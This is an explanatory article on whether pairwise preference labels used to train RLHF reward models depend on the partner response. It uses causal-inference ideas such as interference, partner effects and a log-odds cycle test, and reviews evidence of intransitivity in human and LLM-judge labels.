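# When a preference label depends on the other response: exposure mappings and per-response effects in pairwise comparison data

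## What is a pairwise preference label, and what does causal inference ask of it?

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator (a person or a machine) chose. Developers of large language models collect these labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. They use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a score. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

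A pairwise preference label compares two responses, but a reward model gives each response its own score. Treating that score as the worth of the response assumes that the other response in the comparison, its partner, can be ignored. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under a different treatment, this kind of problem is called interference. It means that one unit's outcome depends on what other units received, as when one person's health depends on whether the neighbours were vaccinated.

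### One label, from prompt to reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against that reward. To illustrate format, the way an answer is structured, Lambert uses a prompt about how to sleep better. Suppose one answer is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark room, and the other is a plan with headings, numbered steps for tonight and a list of daily habits. If an annotator sees the two side by side and picks the plan, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

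Some interfaces have annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response, for example on a five-point or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert reports that developers try to sample responses from the model being trained or a close relative, because models differ in the patterns of their text and the reward model will later have to score text from the model being trained.

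*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind that Meta ran for the chat characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked two alternative responses by how engaging they found them. The alternatives came from a pool of models or from expert-designed prompts for rewriting responses. The team filtered the pairs on several criteria, including differences in length and emoji count, so that the reward model would not learn length as a stand-in for quality. The team then trained two models on the labels, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One reads both responses together and predicts the winner. The other scores each response alone, and its scores guided the reinforcement learning.

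In that last stage, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator compares the new responses with anything, so the meaning of their scores has to carry over from comparisons of other texts.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and thinks it applies mainly to style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure.

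### The Bradley-Terry model

Almost every reward model of this type rests on a formula much older than language models. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*; sports analysts have long used it to rank teams. Each response A to a prompt has a score r(A), and the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between the two scores:

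P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The formula can also be inverted to recover the score gap from a win probability. A win probability p of 0.73 corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), or about 2.7 wins for every loss, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, the gap we started with. The quantity log(p/(1 − p)) is called the log-odds of a win. It is zero for an even contest, positive for a favourite and negative for an underdog, and under the Bradley-Terry model it equals the score gap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use this to show that win frequencies can determine the difference between two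 scores. The scores themselves remain undetermined, since adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no win probability. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each label the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

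The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. In the second case, the training algorithm makes a larger adjustment to the two scores in favour of the chosen response. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 73 of every 100 showings. The 27 contrary labels stop A's lead from growing without limit, and the average loss is lowest when that lead is log(0.73/0.27), or about one point. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

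The formula restricts which win probabilities can occur together. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 2 higher than C, then A must score 3 higher than C and beat it 95 per cent of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three frequencies, and the fitted scores will depend on how often each pair occurs in the data. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free parameters to match them.

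*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each response has a fixed underlying value that does not depend on the response it is compared with. Each annotator perceives the two values with some personal bias and picks the response whose perceived value is higher. The difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution.

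Sun and colleagues also point out that, unlike a competitor in sport, a response in a reward-model dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. By contrast, one public arena that ranks chatbots had recorded more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. With so little data on each response, a reward model can score it only by learning from features it shares with other texts. If a developer wants to know how the same response would have fared against a different one, the dataset usually contains no such comparison.

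### Potential outcomes

Causal inference defines an effect by comparing potential outcomes, which are the outcomes that would follow from each possible action. In *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, Imbens and Rubin use the example of a person with a headache who may or may not take an aspirin. Y(aspirin) and Y(no aspirin) denote the state of the headache an hour later under each action. The causal effect of the aspirin is the comparison between these two outcomes for the same person at the same moment. We can observe at most one of them, because the person either takes the aspirin or doesn't.

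A researcher therefore needs more than one unit (here, a person), some with aspirin and some without, to learn anything about the effect. But there are four ways to assign aspirin to two people, and in principle each person's headache could turn out differently under each. Imbens and Rubin imagine two people with headaches in one room, where the first keeps a headache unless the second takes a tablet and stops complaining. With N people, each has 2 to the power N potential outcomes, as Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) note in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*. With twenty people, each has more than a million.

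The usual solution is the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts. Under the no-interference part, a person's outcome does not depend on other people's treatments. In symbols, Yᵢ(xᵢ; x₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(xᵢ; x′₋ᵢ), where xᵢ is person i's own treatment and x₋ᵢ and x′₋ᵢ are any two assignments for everybody else. This brings the million potential outcomes back down to two.

Vaccines violate this part of the assumption. In *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, Halloran (2024) writes the rate at which a susceptible person catches an infection as the product of three factors: contacts per unit of time, the chance of transmission per contact with an infected person, and the share of the population that is infected. A person's own vaccine lowers the chance of transmission, while other people's vaccines lower the share who are infected. Halloran reports that the main trial of the BNT162b2 COVID-19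 vaccine found 8 cases in 2,214 person-years among the vaccinated and 162 cases in 2,222 person-years in the placebo group. These rates are about 4 and 73 per thousand person-years, so vaccination prevented about 69 cases per thousand. If wide vaccination outside the trial had halved the share of infected people, both rates would have halved, and the same vaccine would have prevented about 35 cases per thousand.

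Randomly choosing who gets the vaccine does not remove the problem, as noted in the study protocol *Comparing the effectiveness of different vaccines* about its own planned analysis. According to *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, serious applied work has moved from arguing that spillovers don't matter to modelling them directly.

The other part of the stability assumption concerns versions of the treatment. If some aspirin tablets are fresh and others have lost their strength, then "took an aspirin" covers two treatments and Y(aspirin) has no single value. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, discuss this as a matter of consistency, the requirement that the observed outcome be the potential outcome for the treatment actually received. In their example, "started breastfeeding"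 may mean a week or three months, with or without supplements, and an estimated effect averages over whatever mix the data contain.

Both parts matter for preference labels. Whether a response wins depends on which partner the developer paired it with. Taking part in a comparison is also a treatment with as many versions as there are partners. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the treatment as the prompt and both responses together, which gives each pair a well-defined potential label but leaves the single response without one.

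### Estimand, estimator and design

Three more terms help separate ideas that are easy to confuse. An estimand is the quantity a study aims to learn, such as the difference between the sleep plan's chance of winning and the single sentence's chance, each against a stated set of partners. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at that quantity. Calculating the share of comparisons each response won is an estimator, and so is fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The design is the set of probabilities with which responses are paired and shown.

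The estimand has to be chosen first, because an estimator will return a number even if nobody has decided what it should measure. Suppose the sleep plan wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with short answers and 50 per cent of those with other long answers. If half its partners are short, it wins 65 per cent overall. If the developer then discards pairs that differ greatly in length, with a filter like the one Nie and colleagues applied, the short partners disappear and the plan wins 50 per cent, although neither the plan nor the annotators' tastes have changed. Both figures are correct averages over different partners, so nobody can call either one biased without first saying which average was wanted.

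Goetghebeur and colleagues complain that researchers tend to choose a method before they have formalised a causal question. Their eight-step procedure defines the estimand in step five and estimates it in step seven. Imbens and Rubin also separate definition from estimation, because estimating an effect requires knowledge of how units came to receive their treatments and defining it does not. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, sets a stricter standard, that the target be stated in terms that exist outside any statistical model. "The reward of this response" has trouble meeting that standard. It has an exact meaning inside the Bradley-Terry formula, but if annotators' choices do not follow the formula, it is unclear what quantity the phrase refers to.

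### Dependence on the partner

A preference label always depends on the other response in the pair, since a response is more likely to win against a weak partner than a strong one. That dependence alone does not show a problem. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. If every change in a response's chance of winning due to its partner counted as harmful interference, every preference dataset would have it, including one that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

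In such a dataset, a response A that scores 1 and a response B that scores 0 might each be compared with three partner responses of different quality.

| Partner's score | A wins | B wins | Difference in win probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points | 1 |
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 7 points | 1 |

A's chance of winning falls from 95 per cent to 12 per cent, and its lead over B in percentage points more than triples and then shrinks, but its lead in log-odds is always 1. The pattern is similar for the vaccine. Halving the share of infected people halved the number of cases that an injection prevents, but the rate among vaccinated people stayed at about 5 per cent of the rate among unvaccinated people.

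Other kinds of dependence remain after a change of scale. For example, A might get a date wrong while B avoids the subject, and annotators might notice the mistake only when the partner gives the right date. A would keep its lead over B against most partners, but it would lose ground against a partner with the right date, and B would not. The lead would then shrink in log-odds as well, and no single score for A would fit both sets of comparisons. A useful definition of interference for preference labels would have to exclude the easy win over a weak partner but include the wrong date.

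## Is the unit of analysis the response or the pair?

Whether preference labels involve interference depends on what we count as a unit. If the treatment is the whole pair, there is no interference, because the partner is part of the treatment. There is interference if each response is a unit with its own outcome, since that outcome depends on the partner. Both descriptions are legitimate, but neither distinguishes the easy-win case from the wrong-date case. Distinguishing them requires a condition on the log-odds, which researchers can check by summing the log-odds around closed loops of responses.

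### The pair as the treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write L(x; y, y′) for the label an annotator would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′. The label is 1 if the annotator would choose y and 0 otherwise. Each annotator has such a potential outcome for every prompt and pair of responses, but a dataset contains only those for the pairs the annotator saw.

The quantity of interest is E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of annotators who would choose y over y′. Three assumptions make it possible to learn this share from recorded labels. Consistency, as before, means that the recorded label is the potential outcome for the pair shown. Unconfoundedness means that which annotator sees which pair is unrelated to what the annotator would choose. Positivity means that every prompt and pair has some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under these assumptions,

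E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The right-hand side is the share of recorded labels for this pair that favour y. By unconfoundedness, the annotators who saw the pair would choose y as often as annotators in general. By consistency, their recorded labels are those choices. Positivity ensures that a large enough dataset includes annotators who saw the pair.

Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. The labels on those answers then come mainly from people who like them, so they overstate how often everyone else would choose them. Assigning prompts at random would fix this. Positivity is harder to satisfy because most pairs of texts never appear in the data, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar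 require it only for the texts' underlying features.

None of the three assumptions involves a score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add the Bradley-Terry formula to derive the difference between two rewards from the win probability. Without the formula, we can still convert each pair's win probability into log-odds, but the log-odds for A against B and for B against C need not add up to the log-odds for A against C.

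Treating the pair as the unit also leaves possible interference between comparisons. An annotator who has just read an excellent answer may judge the next pair by a higher standard. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, address this in survey experiments where respondents choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. They assume that a choice depends only on the profiles in the current task, and check this by comparing respondents' first tasks with their later ones. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) relies on the same assumption.

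The main drawback of analyzing only pairs is that few people want to know about particular pairs. One of the experiments by Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight attributes, six with six possible values and two with two. That allows 186,624 candidates and about 17 billion pairs. The 311 respondents made only six choices each, so almost none of the possible pairs came up even once. Even if researchers could estimate the effect of replacing one pair with another, Hainmueller and colleagues doubt that it would mean much when the pairs differ in several ways at once. They wanted to know things like whether a high income helps a candidate. A developer deciding whether to reward headings has the same kind of question about individual responses.

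### The response as the unit

Statisticians who study roommates have already worked out how to define outcomes that depend on a partner. *Randomization Inference for Peer Effects* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2018) examines whether students' grades depend on their roommates' backgrounds at a Chinese university that randomly assigned students to rooms of four. Some students had entered through the national entrance exam and others by recommendation, often after winning prizes in science Olympiads.

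Here the treatment is a set of roommates. In principle, student i's grade average Yᵢ(z) could depend on the entire room assignment z, including who lives with whom at the other end of the corridor. Li and colleagues make two assumptions to reduce the number of potential outcomes:

1. If a student's own roommates stay the same, the student's outcome stays the same, however the university arranges the other rooms. This allows interference within rooms and rules it out between them.
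2. If the roommates' attributes stay the same, the outcome stays the same, even if the roommates are different people.

Twelve students can be assigned to three rooms of four in 5,775 ways. Under the first assumption, each student has 165 potential outcomes, one for each possible set of three roommates. Under the second, with enough students of both types, each has four, because only the number of roommates admitted by recommendation matters, from zero to three. Li and colleagues call both assumptions strong and note that data from a single experiment cannot test them.

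Rooms of two are closer to preference data. In *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments*, Basse, Ding and colleagues (2021) use the example of first-year students who each have one roommate, whose academic preparation is either high or low. Each student has just two potential outcomes if the roommate can affect the student's grades only through academic preparation. This assumption requires a well-prepared roommate who plays the drums at night to have the same effect as one who doesn't.

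For preference labels, the responses to a prompt correspond to the students, and the pairs correspond to the rooms. Under the first assumption, A's result depends on A's partner and not on how the developer pairs the remaining responses. This is plausible if annotators see one pair at a time and earlier pairs don't influence them. Under the second, only certain attributes of the partner matter, such as its length. This is much more doubtful, since two partners of equal length may differ in whether they give the right date. The Bradley-Terry model also makes this kind of assumption, with the partner's score as the only attribute that matters.

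### Re-pairing and editing

Li and colleagues point out that in most research on interference, people stay in their groups and researchers change who gets a treatment, such as a vaccine. In the dormitory study, the university instead changes who lives together, while the students' attributes stay the same.

A developer can re-pair the responses in preference data or edit them. Re-pairing leaves the responses unchanged but changes which ones are compared, so the sleep plan from the earlier example is compared with another long plan instead of a single sentence. Editing keeps the pair but changes one response, for example by adding headings. In terms of potential outcomes, re-pairing compares L(x; y, y′) with L(x; y, y″), where y″ is the new partner, and editing compares L(x; y, y′) with L(x; y*, y′), where y* is the edited version of y. Re-pairing shows what would happen to the labels if partners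 came from another model. Editing shows whether headings help, which is closer to what reinforcement learning acts on when it changes the responses a model writes.

Each response in a pair can be edited or left unchanged, which gives four combinations. *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (Hait, 2026) defines effects for such combinations in a study of 2,400 couples, where the treatment is retirement and the outcome is each spouse's later depressive symptoms. The direct effect is the change in one spouse's outcome when only that spouse retires. The spillover effect is the change in the same spouse's outcome when only the other one retires. The interaction is how much the effect of both retiring differs from the sum of the direct and spillover effects.

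The same definitions apply to headings. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the first response scores one point lower than the second when neither has headings, and adding headings raises any response's score by one point.

| Which response has headings | Log-odds that the first wins | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 27% |
| First only | 0 | 50% |
| Second only | −2 | 12% |
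| Both | −1 | 27% |

In percentage points, the direct effect on the first response is +23 and the spillover effect is −15. Adding headings to both responses has no net effect, so the interaction is −8. In log-odds, the direct effect is +1, the spillover effect is −1 and the interaction is zero.

Unlike two spouses, who may both become more depressed or both less, two responses in a forced choice cannot both win. Hainmueller and colleagues include this constraint in their definitions by requiring the outcomes within a task to sum to 1. Any edit that raises one response's chance of winning therefore lowers the other's by the same amount, so spillover is built into the format of the label. For example, when headings raise the first response's chance of winning by 23 points, they lower the second's by 23 points.

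However, mirror-image outcomes do not prove that there is any effect. Hait separates statistical dependence within a pair, where the two outcomes are correlated, from causal interference, where changing one member's treatment would change the other's outcome. An annotator who flips a coin produces opposite outcomes in every pair, but editing a response or changing its partner would not alter any response's chance of winning. Once annotators respond to anything in the texts, there is spillover in the ordinary sense, so finding it in a preference dataset is little help in deciding whether one score per response is enough.

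### Partner effects

A more useful definition starts from a comparison of two responses against the same partner. Let ℓ(A, C) be the log-odds that A beats C. Labels are separable if each response has a score r such that

ℓ(A, C) = r(A) − r(C)

for every pair. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, read as a property that labels may or may not have. A's advantage over B against partner C is ℓ(A, C) − ℓ(B, C). A partner effect is the change in that advantage when the partner changes from C to D:

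[ℓ(A, D) − ℓ(B, D)] − [ℓ(A, C) − ℓ(B, C)].

If labels are separable, both brackets equal r(A) − r(B) and the partner effect is zero. Any remaining dependence on the partner is harmless, because a reward model can represent it using only the partner's score.

The effect of a wrong date can depend on the other response. Suppose A gives the wrong date and B avoids the subject. Against an ordinary partner C, A wins 73 per cent of the time and B wins 50 per cent. These are log-odds of about 1 and 0, so A's advantage over B is about 1. Against D, which gives the right date, A wins only 12 per cent of the time and B wins 27 per cent. These are log-odds of about −2 and −1, so A's advantage is about −1. The partner effect is the change in A's advantage, about −2.

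The definition uses log-odds because differences in probability change with the partner even when labels are separable. A score advantage of 1 adds 0.23 to the chance of winning against an equal partner but only 0.07 against one stronger by 3. An analyst who worked with probabilities would mistake this difference for a partner effect. The interaction of −8 points in the headings example arose in the same way.

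The reverse mistake is also possible. Raising a win probability from 0.50 to 0.599 takes the odds from 1 to about 1.5, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.999 takes them from 9 to 999. The two changes are equal in percentage points, but the second is more than ten times as large in log-odds. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) also measures departures from the Bradley-Terry model in log-odds, on the grounds that probabilities are not a linear scale.

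Using log-odds is still a choice, and other models with one score per item use a different curve. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the win probability is the area under a normal curve up to the score difference. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that Thurstone-Mosteller and Bradley-Terry, which uses log-odds, usually give very similar fits in practice. But labels that follow one model exactly will not quite be separable under the other. If three responses have Thurstone-Mosteller scores of 2, 1 and 0, each beats the next one down 84.1 per cent of the time, which is 1.67 in log-odds, and the top one beats the bottom one 97.7 per cent of the time, which is 3.76. Separability in log-odds would require twice 1.67, which is 3.34, or 96.6 per cent. The gap of 0.42 counts as a departure from separability, but it comes entirely from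 the shape of the curve.

A small partner effect near the extremes may therefore come more from the formula than from the annotators. The formula cannot explain the wrong-date case, because A does better than B against C and worse than B against D. Any model that gives each response one score and makes the win probability rise with the score difference must rank A and B the same way against every partner, so a reversal contradicts all such models. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls these linear stochastic transitivity models, with Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller as special cases. For reward models, the log-odds version of separability is still the relevant one, because their training loss assumes the logistic curve.

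### The cycle test

We can check separability without fitting any scores. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that one score per response exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. A cycle is a chain of compared pairs that returns to its starting point, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Reversing the order of a pair flips the sign of its log-odds. The result assumes that chains of compared pairs connect all the responses and that no win probability is exactly 0 or 1.

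One half of the proof is short. If scores exist, the sum around the cycle of three is

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the same happens in a cycle of any length.

For the other half, we assume that the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. We choose any response O as a reference and give it a score of 0. For every other response i, we follow a chain of compared pairs from i to O and define r(i) as the sum of the log-odds along that chain.

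This only works if every chain from i to O gives the same total. Going out along one chain and back along another makes a closed loop, and the sum around the loop is the first chain's total minus the second's. If the loop visits a response more than once, we can split it into smaller cycles and steps that go back and forth over the same pair and cancel. Each piece sums to zero, so the two totals are equal.

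These scores reproduce the log-odds of each compared pair. For a pair i and j, one way to get from i to O is to go to j first and then follow j's chain. Therefore r(i) = ℓ(i, j) + r(j), so ℓ(i, j) = r(i) − r(j). The scores are unique except that we can add the same constant to all of them.

An earlier example fails the test. A beat B with log-odds of 1, B beat C with log-odds of 2, and annotators chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time, which is 0.41 in log-odds. The sum around the cycle is 1 + 2 − 0.41, or about 2.6. Most annotators still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so labels can fail the test even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

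The sum of log-odds around a cycle of three responses is also a partner effect. If B is compared with an identical copy of itself, the log-odds are zero, so A's advantage over B is ℓ(A, B) when the partner is B. When the partner is C, the advantage is ℓ(A, C) − ℓ(B, C). Since ℓ(C, A) = −ℓ(A, C), subtracting the second advantage from the first gives ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A).

Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition to Good, who in 1955 required the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C to equal the odds of A over C, and derived the Bradley-Terry model from this. Luce and Suppes stated it in 1965 as a rule about products of probabilities. If annotators judge each of three pairs once, the model allows their labels to form a cycle, but the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be as likely as the reverse cycle. In the failing example, the first cycle has a probability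 of about 0.26 and the reverse about 0.02. If A had beaten C 95 per cent of the time, as the scores require, both would have a probability of about 0.03.

The condition becomes more demanding as the number of responses grows, because n responses have n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities but only n − 1 free scores. With four responses, there are six pairs and three free scores, so the condition places three independent restrictions on the log-odds. With ten, there are 45 pairs and nine free scores, so it places 36. When annotators have compared only some of the pairs, the number of restrictions is the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1). Xing tests the condition on votes covering 74 pairs of 32 chatbots, which gives 43 restrictions, and finds departures larger than chance would explain.

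When a prompt has only two responses, the difference between their scores can match any win probability exactly. Reward-model datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so a perfect fit to each pair would be no evidence of separability. Testing separability requires either at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in a closed loop and often enough to estimate the win probabilities, or an assumption that links responses across prompts.

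Separability rules out partner effects, but it does not show that the scores measure quality. Xing considers annotators who lean towards familiar formats or concise answers. If this bias adds a fixed amount b(A) to the log-odds of each response A, whichever response it is paired with, and the underlying reward is R(A), the labels are separable with scores R(A) + b(A). The cycles all sum to zero, so the labels pass the test, but the fitted scores can still rank a worse response first because it looks familiar.

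### Left and right

Annotators' choices may depend on which response is on the left or which comes first. If so, showing the same two responses in the opposite order is a different treatment. Hainmueller and colleagues assume that order has no effect, and test this by checking whether estimated effects vary with a profile's position. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention in a footnote that the rewards of the left and right responses could follow different distributions, but otherwise use the same reward function for both.

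Ignoring position can make separable labels fail the cycle test. Suppose three responses are equally good and annotators choose the left one 60 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.41). If A always appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, the log-odds around the cycle sum to about 1.2 instead of zero. The preferences would look cyclic, even though annotators favour the left position and not any particular response.

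We can avoid this by making position part of the treatment, so that in L(x; y, y′), y is on the left and y′ is on the right. With n responses there are n(n − 1) possible displays, twice the number of pairs. Suppose A beats B with log-odds ℓ when position has no effect, and being on the left adds b to a response's log-odds. Then A beats B with log-odds ℓ + b when A is on the left and ℓ − b when A is on the right. These average to ℓ, even if b varies from pair to pair, so the cycle test should use the averages.

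Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, offer a choice between the two approaches. They describe a separate test for order effects. For analysts willing to assume there are none, they force each attribute to have equal and opposite effects on the left and right, which halves the number of coefficients to estimate. They do this by adding a second copy of the data with the sides swapped and the labels reversed.

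Randomising the order and then ignoring it nearly solves the problem, but it averages probabilities instead of log-odds. For example, three responses might have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with a position effect of b = 1, which is large enough that the left response wins 73 per cent of comparisons between equally good responses. With random order, each response beats the next one down 69.0 per cent of the time, and the top one beats the bottom one 84.2 per cent of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0.80 and 1.67, so the sum around the cycle is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.67 = −0.07 instead of zero.

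## Do real preference labels depend on the partner in ways one score cannot capture?

Pooled human votes on chatbots differ slightly from what one score per chatbot would predict, but by more than sampling noise explains. Machine judges' labels often differ more, though how much depends heavily on the judge and on how researchers treat near ties. Neither finding proves that any one annotator has a partner effect. Pooled labels from people with different tastes can fail the cycle test even when each person's own labels would pass it.

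### Human votes on chatbots

Xing's test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare two chatbots' answers. Ties made up 31 per cent of the 57,477 votes. Removing ties, and then chatbot pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

The method splits the observed log-odds into a part that one score per chatbot can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that no set of scores can. The remainder made up 4.2 per cent of the total weighted sum of squares. Noise alone produces some remainder, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of votes per pair as in the real data. The simulated remainders averaged 2.5 per cent, and fewer than one in a hundred was as large as the observed one.

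The departure from a single score per chatbot is real but small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a vote between two evenly matched chatbots carries 1 bit. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. It weakened (p = 0.06) when ties counted as half a win for each side, and lost significance when Xing also included pairs with few votes. The departure was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but each domain had too few votes to confirm this difference.

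Each score from these votes also summarises a chatbot's answers to thousands of different questions, rather than rating a single response. Xing warns that pooling across prompts and people can itself produce cycles. The platform also chose which pairs to show.

### Cycles in machine judgements

Machine judges make it easier to collect closed loops of comparisons on a single prompt, because a researcher can request every comparison with the two answers shown in both orders. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their win rate against a fixed baseline chatbot. They averaged the judge's preference over both orders and counted the instructions on which three answers broke transitivity, for example when the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to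 A.

GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed a cycle on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in strength and on 8.5 per cent when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions, whichever chatbots it compared. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would give a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was therefore close to chance, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases such as favouring an answer for its position.

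Other studies report rates in the same range. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preference labels on long answers to questions, but they measured cycles only in machine judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, report the lowest rates.

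| Study | Judge | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small judges | 0.0% (strict cycles only) |

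The rows are not strictly comparable. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If their rates cover testable triples only, random verdicts would score 50 per cent on their measure, not 25.

Near ties matter even more. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as a violation when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. One score per response can produce this pattern. If A, B and C have scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, a judge that can only detect gaps larger than 1 will see a difference only between A and C.

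Brocai and Becker separated this pattern from strict cycles. Their judges, small versions of GPT-5.4, Ministral and Gemma 3, compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and Brocai and Becker counted the verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. The strict-cycle rate was 0.0 per cent in all twelve combinations of judge and text collection, while between 4 and 29 per cent of triples showed the pattern with two ties.

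This is good evidence that some reported intransitivity is only indecision, but it doesn't establish separability, because majority verdicts can form a perfect ranking without it. Turning close pairs into ties also removes the comparisons most likely to form cycles. Readability is also probably closer to a single quality than "the better answer" is.

Random variation can break transitivity too. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten older models on sets of five items. When the models compared summaries and answered directly, 83 to 96 per cent of the sets contained no cycle. When they reasoned step by step first, only 43 to 82 per cent did. Choosing at random would give 12 per cent. The paper suggests that the written reasoning shifts the standard of judgement from one comparison to the next. But the models with the most cycles were also the least consistent across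 repeated runs, so random variation may explain much of the drop.

To rule out noise, researchers need repeated judgments of each pair. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, collected them from seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit.

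Their test uses a weaker condition than separability. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This holds for any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, whatever that distribution is. A violation means that A beats B at least half the time but does worse than B against C, or that B beats C at least half the time but does worse than C against A. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

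Chawla and colleagues compared the average shortfall from this condition with simulations from a single noisy ordering, and rejected the single ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. The excess over the simulations remained when they held the prompt wording and item order fixed. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The simulations rely on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so the smallest excesses should be treated with some caution. Jokes are the items most similar to the responses in a preference dataset, while isotopes and pedestrians are quite different from them.

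### Rankings that change with the baseline

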